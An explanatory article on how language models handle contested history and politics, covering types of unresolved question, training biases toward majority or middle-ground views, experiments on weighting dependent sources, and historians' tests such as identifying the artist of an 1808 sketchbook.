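# How language models handle unresolved historical questions and political controversies

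## Kinds of unresolved question and what a good answer to each would be

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people consult them as they would an encyclopedia, to find out when something happened, who did it and who was to blame. Many of these questions have an agreed answer, but others are unresolved, either because people who know the evidence still disagree or because the evidence is too thin to decide.

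Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many people lived in the Roman Empire at its peak, and it replies "about 60 million". Nobody can say whether that is right. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, cites estimates from 50 million to over 150 million. The reply is within that range and may be true, but it would mislead anyone who took it for an actual count. "Between 50 and 150 million" is safer but not much better, because most of the familiar estimates are near the bottom of that range. A good answer would give the spread of estimates, explain where the spread comes from, and express only as much confidence as the evidence supports.

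Most tests of language models do not ask unresolved questions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that question-answering tests typically assume a single canonical answer. That assumption works for a question about the capital of Peru, but for contested history and politics the standard has to change with the kind of question. There are at least six kinds worth distinguishing. Depending on the kind, the right reply may be a probability, an account of the competing positions, or a plain statement of fact.

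### How a language model comes by its answers

In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, developers repeatedly adjust a neural network so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The model's ability to write about Rome or Hiroshima starts here. Pretraining also biases the model toward popular claims, because a claim that thousands of people have repeated is easier to predict than one that a few specialists have made, regardless of which has better evidence.

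In later stages, developers train the model towards behaviour they prefer. They give it sample replies to imitate, or they use reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that human raters or automatic checks score highly. The announcement of OpenAI's recent model *GPT-6 Astra* lists pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (fitting a model's behaviour to human intentions) as the work behind it.

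Later training is also where a company's policy on controversy gets in. The developers of the Arabic-centred models described in *Jais 2* (2026) wrote instructions for generating sample replies about sovereignty disputes. They asked for balance, for no charged framing, and for a fair account of "the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims", with a refusal wherever a reply could not safely and accurately meet the guidelines. (Which country's claims, in a dispute between two, the wording leaves open.)

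Reasoning mode and web search both affect how a model answers a question. In reasoning mode, the model writes out intermediate steps before its final reply. It can use these steps to weigh evidence, but also to build a longer case for its first guess. With web search, the software fetches pages when the user asks a question, and the model uses them in its reply. Search can supply a recent article or an obscure source that pretraining missed, or just as easily a government's press release.

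Researchers who want to score thousands of replies rarely have enough historians to read them. Many therefore use a model judge, a second language model that scores each reply against written criteria. Judges can differ a good deal. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to compare replies with a factual account of each event. One judge marked 28.5% of the replies from Mistral-7B, a small model, as departing from the facts, while another marked 39.1%. All three agreed on the best and worst of the five models tested, so those two rankings deserve more trust than any single percentage.

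### Checkable questions

Some unsolved questions have answers that anyone can confirm or refute once someone proposes one. The key to a cipher is the clearest example, because anyone can see whether it turns the text into readable sentences. Another example is the question of who drew an anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra proposed an artist and that a little-known archival source then confirmed the proposal.

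A good answer to this kind of question names one candidate, lays out the chain of evidence for that choice, and identifies a finding that would disprove it, such as a letter placing the supposed artist in London that summer. Until someone has checked, the answer should also say how likely the proposal is to be right. Balance matters little here. A list of five candidates, all treated equally, only helps organise the search.

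### Questions the evidence leaves open

Historians are unlikely to find an archive that settles how many people lived in the Roman Empire. The emperors held regular censuses in the provinces, but almost all of that data is lost. The ancient historian Myles Lavan writes, "The short answer is that we do not know" (*How should historians represent mathematically what we know about the population*, University of St Andrews, 2018).

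A run of census totals for Roman citizens survives, but historians disagree about whom the officials were counting, and no ancient text settles the question. *Roman population size* (Scheidel, 2007) describes the problem. The total rose from about 900,000 in 70/69 BCE to 4,063,000 in 28 BCE, under Augustus. Rome had extended citizenship to the far north of Italy in between, but that alone cannot explain a rise of more than fourfold. One school, the "low count", holds that the earlier censuses listed grown men and that Augustus added women and children, which would give Italy some 5.5 to 6.5 million people, including slaves. The "high count" holds that the officials went on listing only grown men and that the earlier censuses had missed a great many of them. Men over 17 made up roughly a third of such a population, so the high count implies over 12 million citizens in 28 BCE and, with slaves,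 an Italy of 15 to 17 million people by 14 CE.

Estimates for the whole empire rely on these figures for Italy, and they are for different dates. Of the figures Lavan lists, Bruce Frier's 46 million is for the reign of Augustus, while Scheidel's 59 to 72 million is for 164 CE, just before a great epidemic. Frier's estimate rises by about a third between those two dates, so part of the apparent disagreement comes from the difference in dates. The top of the range deserves more suspicion than the bottom because, according to Scheidel, supporters of the high count had not yet offered a total for the whole empire as of 2007.

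Lavan proposes answering with a probability distribution, which states how likely each possible value is, given the evidence. The journal article *Epistemic uncertainty, subjective probability, and ancient history* (2019) criticizes the usual single figure for leaving historians' beliefs about other values "unclear or unexamined". A chatbot following this advice might say (the numbers are illustrative) that the total population in 164 CE was probably between 55 and 80 million, with perhaps one chance in ten that it passed 100 million. Historians can also use distributions in further calculations. For example, when they multiply population by consumption per head to estimate the size of the Roman economy, they can carry the uncertainty of both figures through to the result.

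Some historians will feel that this misuses probability, because the size of the Roman population was not a random event. Lavan replies that a probability can measure a degree of belief given the evidence, which is the Bayesian view. That seems enough to justify expressing estimates as probabilities. It does not show that any particular speaker's numbers are good, and nobody can check a chatbot's "one in ten" against the true total.

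A reply should also separate what historians have direct evidence for from what they infer. Hauser and colleagues used Seshat, a databank of over 600 past societies whose compilers mark every entry as "evidenced" or "inferred". A chatbot can do the same in a sentence by saying that the census total is on record but the number of women and children is inferred.

### Questions of cause and interpretation

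Historians still disagree about why the First World War started in 1914, but not for lack of evidence. The historian Annika Mombauer, introducing a pair of interviews for the Open University, speaks of "mountains of documents" and thousands of books.

The BBC's *World War One* feature asked ten historians who started the war. Max Hastings thought that no one nation deserved all the responsibility but that Germany deserved most, because it alone could have halted the slide to war at any time in July 1914 by withdrawing its "blank cheque", the promise of support to Austria-Hungary. Richard Evans named Serbia, for its expansionist nationalism and its backing of the Black Hand, the secret society linked to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Both knew the documents, but Hastings was asking who could have stopped the war and Evans was asking who had caused the crisis. Because they had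 different ideas of what it means to start a war, a newly discovered telegram would not settle their disagreement.

So the reader needs to know who holds each position, what evidence it rests on, and where its holders disagree with the others. A probability is the wrong form of reply because "Germany, 60%" suggests a hidden fact that might one day be discovered. One fair measure of a reply that describes the positions is viewpoint coverage, the share of the defensible views that it includes.

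A good answer sets out the defensible positions and shows how opinion has shifted, because historians do abandon positions. *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (Mulligan, 2016) describes over a century of argument in which each consensus proved "fragile and short-lived". Political concerns shaped the debate from the start, but have mattered less as the war recedes. Between the wars, a comfortable consensus formed that the powers had slid into the conflict together and shared responsibility for it. The German historian Fritz Fischer overturned that view in the 1960s, as Mombauer recounts in an article for the Open University (2019). A faithful summary of the literature in 1955 would have presented shared responsibility as settled, shortly before Fischer's work.

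### Moral judgements on the past

The question of whether the United States was justified in dropping an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945 contains several smaller questions, some of them historical. Would Japan have surrendered soon anyway? How much did the Soviet entry into the war matter? How many people would an invasion or a longer blockade have killed, and what did American leaders believe about this when they made their decision? There is evidence on all of these, and a reply can be more confident about some than others.

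The rest of the question is one of moral principle. Someone who believes that no state may deliberately kill civilians on that scale will condemn the bombing even if the highest estimate of the lives it saved is correct, while someone who judges acts by the total number of deaths will want to see the estimate first. A good answer reports the historical evidence, then explains which verdict follows from each principle. The user should then be able to tell whether a disagreement with a friend is about Japan's situation in 1945 or about whether killing civilians can be justified.

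It is harder to say whether the chatbot should then give its own verdict. A company whose chatbot talks to much of the public has reason to hold back, because a slight lean repeated across millions of conversations could shift opinion. But some moral questions are settled, and a model that gave a balanced account of whether the Atlantic slave trade was wrong would be making a serious mistake.

### Facts that depend on whose authority one accepts

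The question "Which country is Loaita Cay in?" has no agreed answer, because China, Vietnam and the Philippines all claim the cay, which is one of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a test that estimates the size of language models from how many facts they can recall. The test's answers came from the public database Wikidata, which listed the cay under Vietnam. The developers dropped that question, but for Cape Plaka in Crimea, listed under Ukraine, they kept the database's answer and added a caveat.

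Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, describe such cases as factual questions with several legitimate answers, "depending on whose sources and authorities one recognises". When the question is who a place belongs to, a good answer says who governs it, who claims it and who recognises which claim. For example, Russia has occupied Crimea since 2014, and Crimea is still internationally recognised as part of Ukraine. Neither statement needs a probability or a hedge, and a reply that includes such facts may leave little to be evasive about.

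Bad answers are usually too vague. *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) quotes an early version of ChatGPT, which called the ownership of Transnistria "a complex and disputed issue" and said the outcome depended on the parties' willingness to agree. That is true but tells the user almost nothing. A more useful answer would say that Transnistria is a breakaway strip of Moldova with its own government, and that no member state of the United Nations recognises it as independent. Answers can also fail in the opposite way, by naming one owner without mentioning the dispute. Fane and Surdeanu tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata and found that none reliably acknowledged that a dispute existed, and that reasoning mode hurt more than it helped.

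### Events settled but denied

In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym, in the Urals. Radiation spread across the region and the authorities evacuated contaminated villages. Soviet officials said nothing, or spoke of a small industrial accident, and dismissed reports of radiation as rumours or foreign lies. The explosion is an established fact, though the Soviet government worked for a long time to make it look like an unresolved question. The Holocaust is also an established fact. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, and this is not in doubt just because some people deny it.

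A good answer here states plainly what happened and, when the denial is relevant, reports it as a fact about the deniers, as in "Soviet officials hid the explosion." The sentence "Some say there was an explosion, while Soviet officials described a minor accident" is false balance, which presents two accounts as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. Ortu and colleagues gave their model judges a four-point scale for replies that strayed from the facts. It ranks false balance just above leaving out or softening the worst of an event, and two steps above endorsing the denial outright.

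A reply can also be wrong without denying anything. One model in the same study, asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, described a dam burst that swept away villages and killed hundreds. The request had not mentioned Kyshtym or radiation, so the false account looks more like invention to fill a gap than like Soviet propaganda, though it would misinform a museum visitor either way.

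Ortu and colleagues measure historical revisionism, which they define as reinterpreting or altering historical facts to serve a political, ideological or cultural agenda. Historians also use the word neutrally, for any reinterpretation of an accepted account. Avan Fata, in a survey of the scholarship on 1914 for *History Is Now Magazine*, describes "revisionist-orthodox debates" just after the First World War without suggesting that the revisionists were frauds. Holocaust deniers like to call themselves revisionists because the neutral sense lends them respectability. A chatbot therefore cannot judge a claim by the label. If later training taught it to distrust everything called "revisionist", it would wrongly distrust ordinary scholarship, and if it treated all revisionism as a school of thought, it would present Holocaust denial as a legitimate position.

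### Why one rule of balance cannot serve all six

Giving both sides equal space works tolerably for the causes of the First World War and for Hiroshima. It creates false balance when applied to Kyshtym, and for Crimea it can produce two paragraphs of national claims that leave out the one fact a traveller would need, which is who governs the place.

Following the majority of experts works better for questions about the Holocaust. It doesn't help with the moral part of the Hiroshima question, because historians have no special authority over moral principles. It is questionable even for the size of the Roman population. The low count has long dominated the field, but Scheidel, whose own estimates follow it, still warns that research "cannot be reduced to a popularity contest".

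A model therefore has to decide what kind of question it has been asked before it can answer well, and people can dispute that decision. A government that denies a massacre, for example, will insist that historians are divided. Questions also change kind as evidence and argument accumulate. In 2007 Scheidel wrote that even the order of magnitude of Roman population figures was in dispute. By 2023 the historian Bret Devereaux thought the argument about Italy had largely settled on 4 to 5 million free people (ACOUP's *Collections*, 2023). A settled event can also raise open questions. The Holocaust certainly happened, but historians still argue about when the Nazi leadership decided on it. A chatbot that answered a question about the timing of that decision with a lecture on denial would have misunderstood the person asking.

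People often combine several kinds of question in one. "Who is to blame for Crimea?" involves a fact about who controls the territory, a dispute over who has authority there, an argument about what caused the annexation, and a moral judgement. A good answer states plainly who controls Crimea, says who recognises which claim, sets out the competing explanations of the annexation with the evidence for each, and explains which standard of blame leads to which verdict.

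## How reasoning about a controversy differs from repeating its sources

Two chatbots could give the same answer to "Who is to blame for Crimea?", word for word, but reach it differently. One might repeat the most common answer, or mix of answers, in its sources without weighing the evidence. The other might reason through the question, which here means basing its answer on the evidence and changing it when the evidence changes. A user cannot tell from a single reply which happened. The difference becomes visible only when the evidence changes, for instance when a key document turns out to be a forgery.

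### Why predicting text favours the common view

During pretraining, a language model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The lower the probability it gave the word that actually came next, the larger the penalty. Suppose a thousand passages lead up to a statement of who started a medieval fire, and 800 of them name the bishop while 200 name the mayor. A model minimizes its total penalty by giving the bishop a probability of 80% and the mayor 20%. The penalty is the same whether the 800 authors had examined the evidence or copied one another.

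The chatbot picks words using these probabilities, and most settings favour the likelier ones. If it always picks the likeliest word, an 80% majority in the sources becomes 100% of the replies, and none of them mention the mayor.

Developers often delete near-identical passages before training, which reduces the effect of reprints but not of retellings. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that a standard duplicate detector linked 92% of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that a language model had reworded. The same detector would probably miss an author's retelling of an old chronicle.

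A language model's tendency to repeat the common view is limited because it predicts each word from the text before it. After a description of a charter, its handwriting and its date, the most likely next sentence is the conclusion a careful author would draw from them. To predict such passages well, a model has to learn some habits of inference. Reinforcement learning can strengthen those habits when answers can be checked, because a correct proof is rewarded however rare it was in the training text. For an unresolved question, the developer has no correct answer to reward, so the reward has to depend on what raters like.

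Replies that take a middle position may get the highest average score from raters. Suppose half the raters blame a bishop for an event, half blame a mayor, and all of them score replies out of 10. A reply that blames only one of the men gets 9 from the raters who agree and 3 from the rest, an average of 6. A reply that says "Historians disagree, and both men may have played a part" gets 7 from everybody. Training then favours the second reply, even if the evidence against the mayor is strong. Written policies can have the same effect more directly, as when the developers of Jais 2 asked for balance in every sample reply about a sovereignty dispute.

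In a January 2025 post, *The leading AI models are now good historians*, the historian Benjamin Breen called language models "exquisitely well-tuned machines for finding the median viewpoint on a given issue". Strictly, a median is a middle position, so the word fits later training better than pretraining. Breen's remark came from noticing that students' work was starting to sound alike, not from a measurement.

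The post as a whole is much more favourable than that remark. Breen tested GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long since superseded, on material that included a sixteenth-century Italian map and a Mexican medical manuscript. He judged the two OpenAI models "almost shockingly good" at several core historical skills. Their supposedly daring interpretations were well informed but predictable, about what a class of graduate students would come up with. In *The leading AI models are now very good historians*, Simon Willison (2025) stressed that Breen had given the models the source documents, so he was not testing recall. This makes the predictability more interesting, because it appeared even when the models had the evidence.

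### Five books and one chronicle

An invented example shows how much reasoning about a controversy can differ from repeating its sources. Accounts A and B give different dates for the founding of a monastery. Five history books support A, but all five took the date from one chronicle. A charter and a letter, written independently, support B. Before seeing this evidence, a historian thinks A and B are equally likely. Each independent source is twice as likely to give its date if that date is right as if the other date is right, so it doubles the odds in favour of its date.

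Someone who counts every book multiplies by 2 five times for A, which makes 32, and twice for B, which makes 4. Those odds of 32 to 4 give A a probability of 32/36, or 89%. Someone who counts the chronicle once gets 2 for A and 4 for B, which gives B a probability of 4/6, or 67%. A model that only reproduced its sources would do neither calculation and would name A about 71% of the time, because five of the seven texts give A. It would name A every time if the software always chose the most likely answer.

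Counting the chronicle once assumes that the five authors added nothing of their own, but one of them may also have seen the monastery's accounts. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a formula for such cases. If *k* sources have normally distributed errors with correlation *r*, they are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Five pure copies (*r* = 1) are worth one source, and five unconnected books (*r* = 0) are worth five. As a rough guide, the books here are worth two sources at *r* = 0.375, which makes A and B level. So the verdict depends on how closely the authors followed the chronicle, and historians could reasonably disagree about that.

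Comparing what several books say about a date may not show whether they reached it independently or copied it from one another. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method that looks only at the content of reports can always tell copying from independent agreement. Two honest witnesses may happen to use the same words, and a copyist may reword the whole report. Historians therefore also check footnotes, who had access to which archive, and whether two texts share mistakes. A model needs this kind of information too, but text with the footnotes removed may not contain it.

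Treating repeated reports on the same document as independent can make the stated range of a combined estimate much less reliable. Bara had a language model report repeatedly on synthetic documents and combined its reports with a formula that made this assumption. The formula's range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report on a document, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document.

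### Removing or adding a piece of evidence

A model's written reasoning may not be the process that produced its answer, so its explanation may not show whether it weighed the sources. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) lists unfaithful explanations among the findings of earlier work. Researchers therefore change something about the evidence and check whether the answer changes.

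In the monastery example, different changes ought to have very different effects:

| Change to the evidence | Share of texts giving A | Probability of A, counting every book | Probability of A, counting the chronicle once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 89% | 33% |
| Remove one of the five books | 67% | 80% | 33% |
| Add a sixth book that copies the chronicle | 75% | 94% | 33% |
| Remove the charter | 83% | 94% | 50% |
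| Add a third independent document for B | 63% | 80% | 20% |

Removing the charter moves all three columns the same way, so a tester who did only that might mistake a crude count of texts for reasoning. Adding or removing a copied book is more revealing, because it should not change a reasoned answer.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) describes ways to vary the evidence by degrees: dropping about half the sentences, replacing every sentence with one that conflicts with it, or keeping them all and adding sentences that contradict half of them. A researcher can then check whether the model's confidence changes by a sensible amount as well as in the right direction.

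This test is weaker for famous controversies because removing a document from the prompt does not remove it from the pretraining data. An answer that stays the same may still depend on evidence the researcher thought was gone. Prior knowledge can have a strong effect. When Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about well-known facts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% of them without a supporting report and 16% with three reprints of a report. Its acceptance of true updates to known facts rose from 6% to 11%, so it usually kept its prior knowledge even when that knowledge was outdated.

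*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models changed their answers much less often when given balanced, contradictory documents. The models may be responding properly to balanced evidence, or they may be keeping their answers regardless of the evidence. To tell which, a researcher has to add a strong new document on one side and see whether the models change their answers.

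### Revealing that sources are dependent

Another test is to tell the model about the chronicle. An answer of 89% for A is reasonable without that information, but the answer should fall to about 33% once the model has it. A model that repeats the majority will still answer 89%.

Metales and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 80 false claims about invented people, so no model could already know the answer. They showed the models each claim in a single news report, in three identical reprints from different outlets, in the same reprints with a note that all came from one wire story, and in three differently worded reports. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small models from Meta and Microsoft. The figures are the share of false claims each model accepted as true.

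| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints with the note | Three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models counted each copy as further evidence and effectively ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note but overcorrected. Three copies of one story are no stronger evidence than the story itself, so acceptance should have returned to about 64%, the level for a single report. Instead it fell to zero, and in most cases the model called the claim false, even though a single wire story weakly supports a claim. It treated true claims about invented people in nearly the same way. When the researchers let it answer "Unsure", it did so every time, which is a much better response. The forced choice between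 true and false therefore partly explains the result.

None of these four models is recent. More encouragingly, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models heavily discounted exact repetitions. Rewording seems to be the harder problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. *Rational Synthesizers* found that a large Llama model gained less from paraphrases than from distinct documents, while smaller models sometimes gave the paraphrases more weight. History books resemble this harder case because they reword their sources.

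*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models generally prefer the more credible source when sources conflict, but that repeating the less credible one can reverse this preference. Instructions in the prompt do not fully prevent the reversal.

A model can also notice a fact about its sources and then not use it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented disputes between two sources. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, the other in four of eight. They then swapped the two track records. Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open-weight model, identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, yet the swap had no effect on which side it chose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and changed sides completely after the swap. A chatbot that behaved like Qwen could explain that all five books rely on the chronicle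 and then conclude that the weight of scholarship favours A.

Once a trusted record settled the dispute, nearly all the stronger models gave the right answer. They differed while the evidence still conflicted, as it normally does for an unresolved question.

A test that tells a model its sources are dependent can mislead, because it also hints at the answer the researcher wants. To separate obedience from good judgement, Shao and colleagues built small artificial cases with six reports from two sources, for which they could calculate the exact probability. They told the models how closely the reports depended on one another, then instructed them to count each source once. In 744 of the cases, each source's reports had erred independently, so following the instruction meant discarding good evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost exactly in all 744 and ended up further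 from the right answer. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 and ended up closer on average. Scoring the models only on whether they followed the instruction would have ranked the less accurate ones higher.

### Changing what should not matter

The order in which two documents appear is not a reason to judge them differently. Zhang and colleagues changed the order of reports in the prompt while keeping the times of the events fixed. This shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.2. *Rational Synthesizers* also reports that models were less likely to abandon an answer when the evidence confirming it came first.

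Large shifts of this kind undermine any claim that a model is weighing evidence. Stability supports such a claim much less strongly, because a model that recites the textbook view will give the same answer however anyone words the question. Shifts also need careful interpretation. When Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt with irrelevant material, the Qwen model's order effect fell from 42 points to 16, but the padding is unlikely to have taught the model to reason.

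Some changes in wording are relevant to the answer. "Who started the First World War?" and "Who could have stopped it?" deserve different answers, and asking a question in another language may lead a model to draw on different sources. Researchers have to decide beforehand which changes should not affect the answer, and on a political question that decision may be controversial.

### Supplying a document the model has not seen

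Suppose an archivist finds a letter in which the monastery's first abbot gives the date. No book has discussed the letter, so a model that uses it properly cannot simply be repeating what books say. To answer well, the model would consider who wrote the letter and when, compare it with the charter, and give more weight to the date the letter supports.

A model that changes its answer after reading a new document may seem to be reasoning when it is only being gullible. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims about invented people after a single report, so almost any new document would have changed its answer. A fair test needs a worthless document alongside the good one, such as a letter in a style of handwriting from three centuries after its supposed date. *Evidence Integration* found that models adopted another system's errors more often when these matched answers they already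 found plausible, so a forgery that supports the standard account may be the hardest kind to catch. Models also gave a document more or less weight depending on its label, even when nothing in the conversation confirmed where it came from.

It is also hard to be sure that a document is new to the model. An unpublished letter may closely match a published one, or a scholar may have paraphrased it in an 1890 footnote. Invented documents avoid this problem, but they usually lack the damage, gaps and odd spellings that make real ones difficult.

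### Models trained only on old text

A stricter way to rule out repetition is to keep the conclusion out of the model's training data. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed doing this with physics. In the version that Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes, researchers would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis means this as a test of general intelligence, but it would also distinguish reasoning from repetition, because no text from 1911 or earlier contains the finished theory.

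Early results are modest. The journalist Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), describes Michael Hla's attempt with a model trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of physical effects known at the time and the lift thought experiment that later helped Einstein. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing physics that was plausible for the period but showed little grasp of how the effects were related.

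*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model trained on English text from before 1931 and tested on computer programming. Given a few examples of Python code, the model solved some very simple problems. In one, it was shown code that scrambled a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the code to unscramble the message by changing a plus to a minus. The change was tiny, but the model could not have copied the answer from its training text.

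Later knowledge can easily leak into models trained only on old texts, through a modern editor's introduction or a wrong date in a library catalogue. An early version of the model talkie knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the released version knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their texts heavily and checked how well their model, TypewriterLM, predicted short descriptions of 2,344 events. Its predictions got worse for events after its 1913 cutoff, while those of a modern model stayed about equally good throughout. This suggests that the cutoff mostly held, but some later text could still have got through, and a single relevant sentence might be enough to explain an apparent discovery by the model.

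*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to act as if it knew nothing after some date does not reliably remove what it knows. Further training on old books does not solve this, because the model already has the later knowledge. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model limited to text from before 1840, does not count a modern model further trained on old books as having a cutoff.

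A failure is also hard to interpret, because these models are far smaller than current commercial ones and learned from much less text, much of it badly scanned. Hla's result is therefore weak evidence of what a frontier system could do under the same limit. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that the obstacle is more basic, and that language models lack a mechanism for inventing a new explanation when data are scarce. A recent result in mathematics makes that hard to accept as a general rule. Zhang Jiaxin reports that in May 2026 AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance, but said it combined ideas already in the literature. Models can evidently reach conclusions that nobody had written down, but historians cannot check a new account of why a war began the way mathematicians can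 check a refutation.

To adapt the test to history, researchers would train a model on text up to 1955, when shared responsibility for the First World War still looked settled. They would then give it the German government papers that Fischer used and see whether it began to doubt that view. The idea is plausible, since *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions a family of models, Ranke-4B, with limits from 1913 to 1946. Copyright is one obstacle. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because later works had not yet entered the public domain in the United States. Scoring would be another, since Fischer's critics had arguments too, and a model could read the papers, disagree with Fischer and still have reasoned well.

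### When repeating the literature is the right answer

Human historians also depend on their literature. Nobody who teaches a survey course has read the charters behind every date in the lectures, so it would be odd to condemn a chatbot for the same reliance. People also make the mistake in the monastery example. Bara cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (2019) in which participants double counted information from a common source.

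Users often ask for the literature itself. If a student asks what historians think about 1914, a chatbot that answered with its own theory instead would fail at the task. Agreement among experts is also evidence, provided they examined the documents separately. If they all relied on the same material, additional experts strengthen that evidence only up to a point. Bara points to work by Dietrich and List (2004) on juries whose members all judge from one shared body of evidence. Adding jurors no longer brings the majority close to certainty, because the shared evidence may be misleading.

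A stronger reason for some deference is that a model too ready to discount sources as dependent could reject a sound consensus. People who deny a well-documented atrocity often claim that the witnesses copied one another, and Shao and colleagues found that capable models will discount good evidence when a prompt tells them to. A model therefore needs grounds for calling sources either dependent or independent.

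For most users, a model need not choose between summarizing the sources and giving a verdict. A good reply about the monastery would say that most books give date A, that all of these take it from one chronicle, and that a charter and a letter independently support date B. This reports the literature accurately and includes the shared source, which makes date A less likely than it would be if the books were independent.

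## Historians' reports of giving models unsolved problems

Experiments on evidence mostly use invented people and artificial disputes, because researchers have to know the right answer to score the model. In less controlled tests in the autumn of 2026, several historians and amateur codebreakers gave commercial models real problems that had no published solution and reported the results.

### An anonymous sketchbook from 1808

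Mark Humphries, who studies the fur trade at Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario, came across a sketchbook in 2022 in the catalogue of Yale's Beinecke Library. An unknown artist had filled 34 of its 84 pages with pictures of a journey in 1808. The pictures start with the coast of Newfoundland, seen from a passing ship, and continue through Lower Canada (now Quebec) to Fort William on Lake Superior. Most have captions in a distinctive hand, but only three have dates. The book is valuable because it shows places around the Great Lakes that no longer existed a few years later. Humphries spent many hours trying to identify the artist but could not.

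OpenAI let Humphries test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and he gave it the sketchbook as a task he expected to be impossible. After 22 minutes, with very little prompting, the model's answer was Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, vicomte de Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British army.

The first clue came from the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026). His entry for 6 June 1808 mentions Chabot's departure for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay. One of the three dated pictures shows the Chaudière Falls, at present-day Ottawa, on 8 June, which fits that departure date. This match rules out nearly all of the thousands of people who travelled the route in the early nineteenth century, but not Chabot's two companions, who were on the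 same journey.

The model then found a footnote in the historian Juliette Reboul's 2014 doctoral thesis that mentions a diary Chabot kept on the trip. The diary survives on microfilm in the Lafayette Collection, with copies at Cleveland State University. The model had not seen the diary, but predicted that it would confirm Chabot as the artist and recommended that Humphries consult it.

Humphries ordered reproductions. Geekweek Interia's *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika* (2026) reports that the handwriting looked identical to that of the captions, though Humphries says he is no handwriting expert. The dates and places also matched. In the entry for 18 June, when Chabot arrived at Fort St. Joseph on Lake Huron, Chabot wrote "I made a sketch" and described the same view of the fort that appears in the Yale book.

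The dates and places are the weakest evidence, because a diary by McGillivray would have matched them about as well. The handwriting is stronger evidence, and the entry about the fort is stronger still. If someone else were the artist, two members of the party would have had to draw the fort from the same spot and write in much the same hand. Humphries considers the question settled, and that seems right.

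The prediction is more impressive than the speed. It is easy to find a story that fits the documents already at hand, but the model made a claim about a diary it had not read, and the diary could easily have proved it wrong. The diary might have been in a different hand, or might have put Chabot in Montreal on the day someone drew the fort. The model also could not have been repeating a published conclusion, because nobody had published one.

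Humphries also gave the problem to Anthropic's Fable 5.2. It too named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but did not find the diary. Its answer was also correct but much less useful, because Humphries had no way to confirm the name.

### The curators who had already found Chabot

In his first post, on 24 November, Humphries thought it unlikely that a human could replicate what the model had done. The next day he told Business Insider that people could do it, but they would have to check each of the several hundred names in the records. He doubted that anyone would spend years on the task. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026), is based on the interview.

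Humphries (2026), in *The Implications of Fast History*, reports that Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park, contacted him after reading the first post. Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had already identified Chabot two years earlier while preparing a museum exhibit, and Zettek later found the diary too. They had not published the result or put it online. By Humphries' account, their research went much like the model's. Humphries had unknowingly prompted their research by sending the drawing of Fort St. Joseph to Parks Canada in January 2023.

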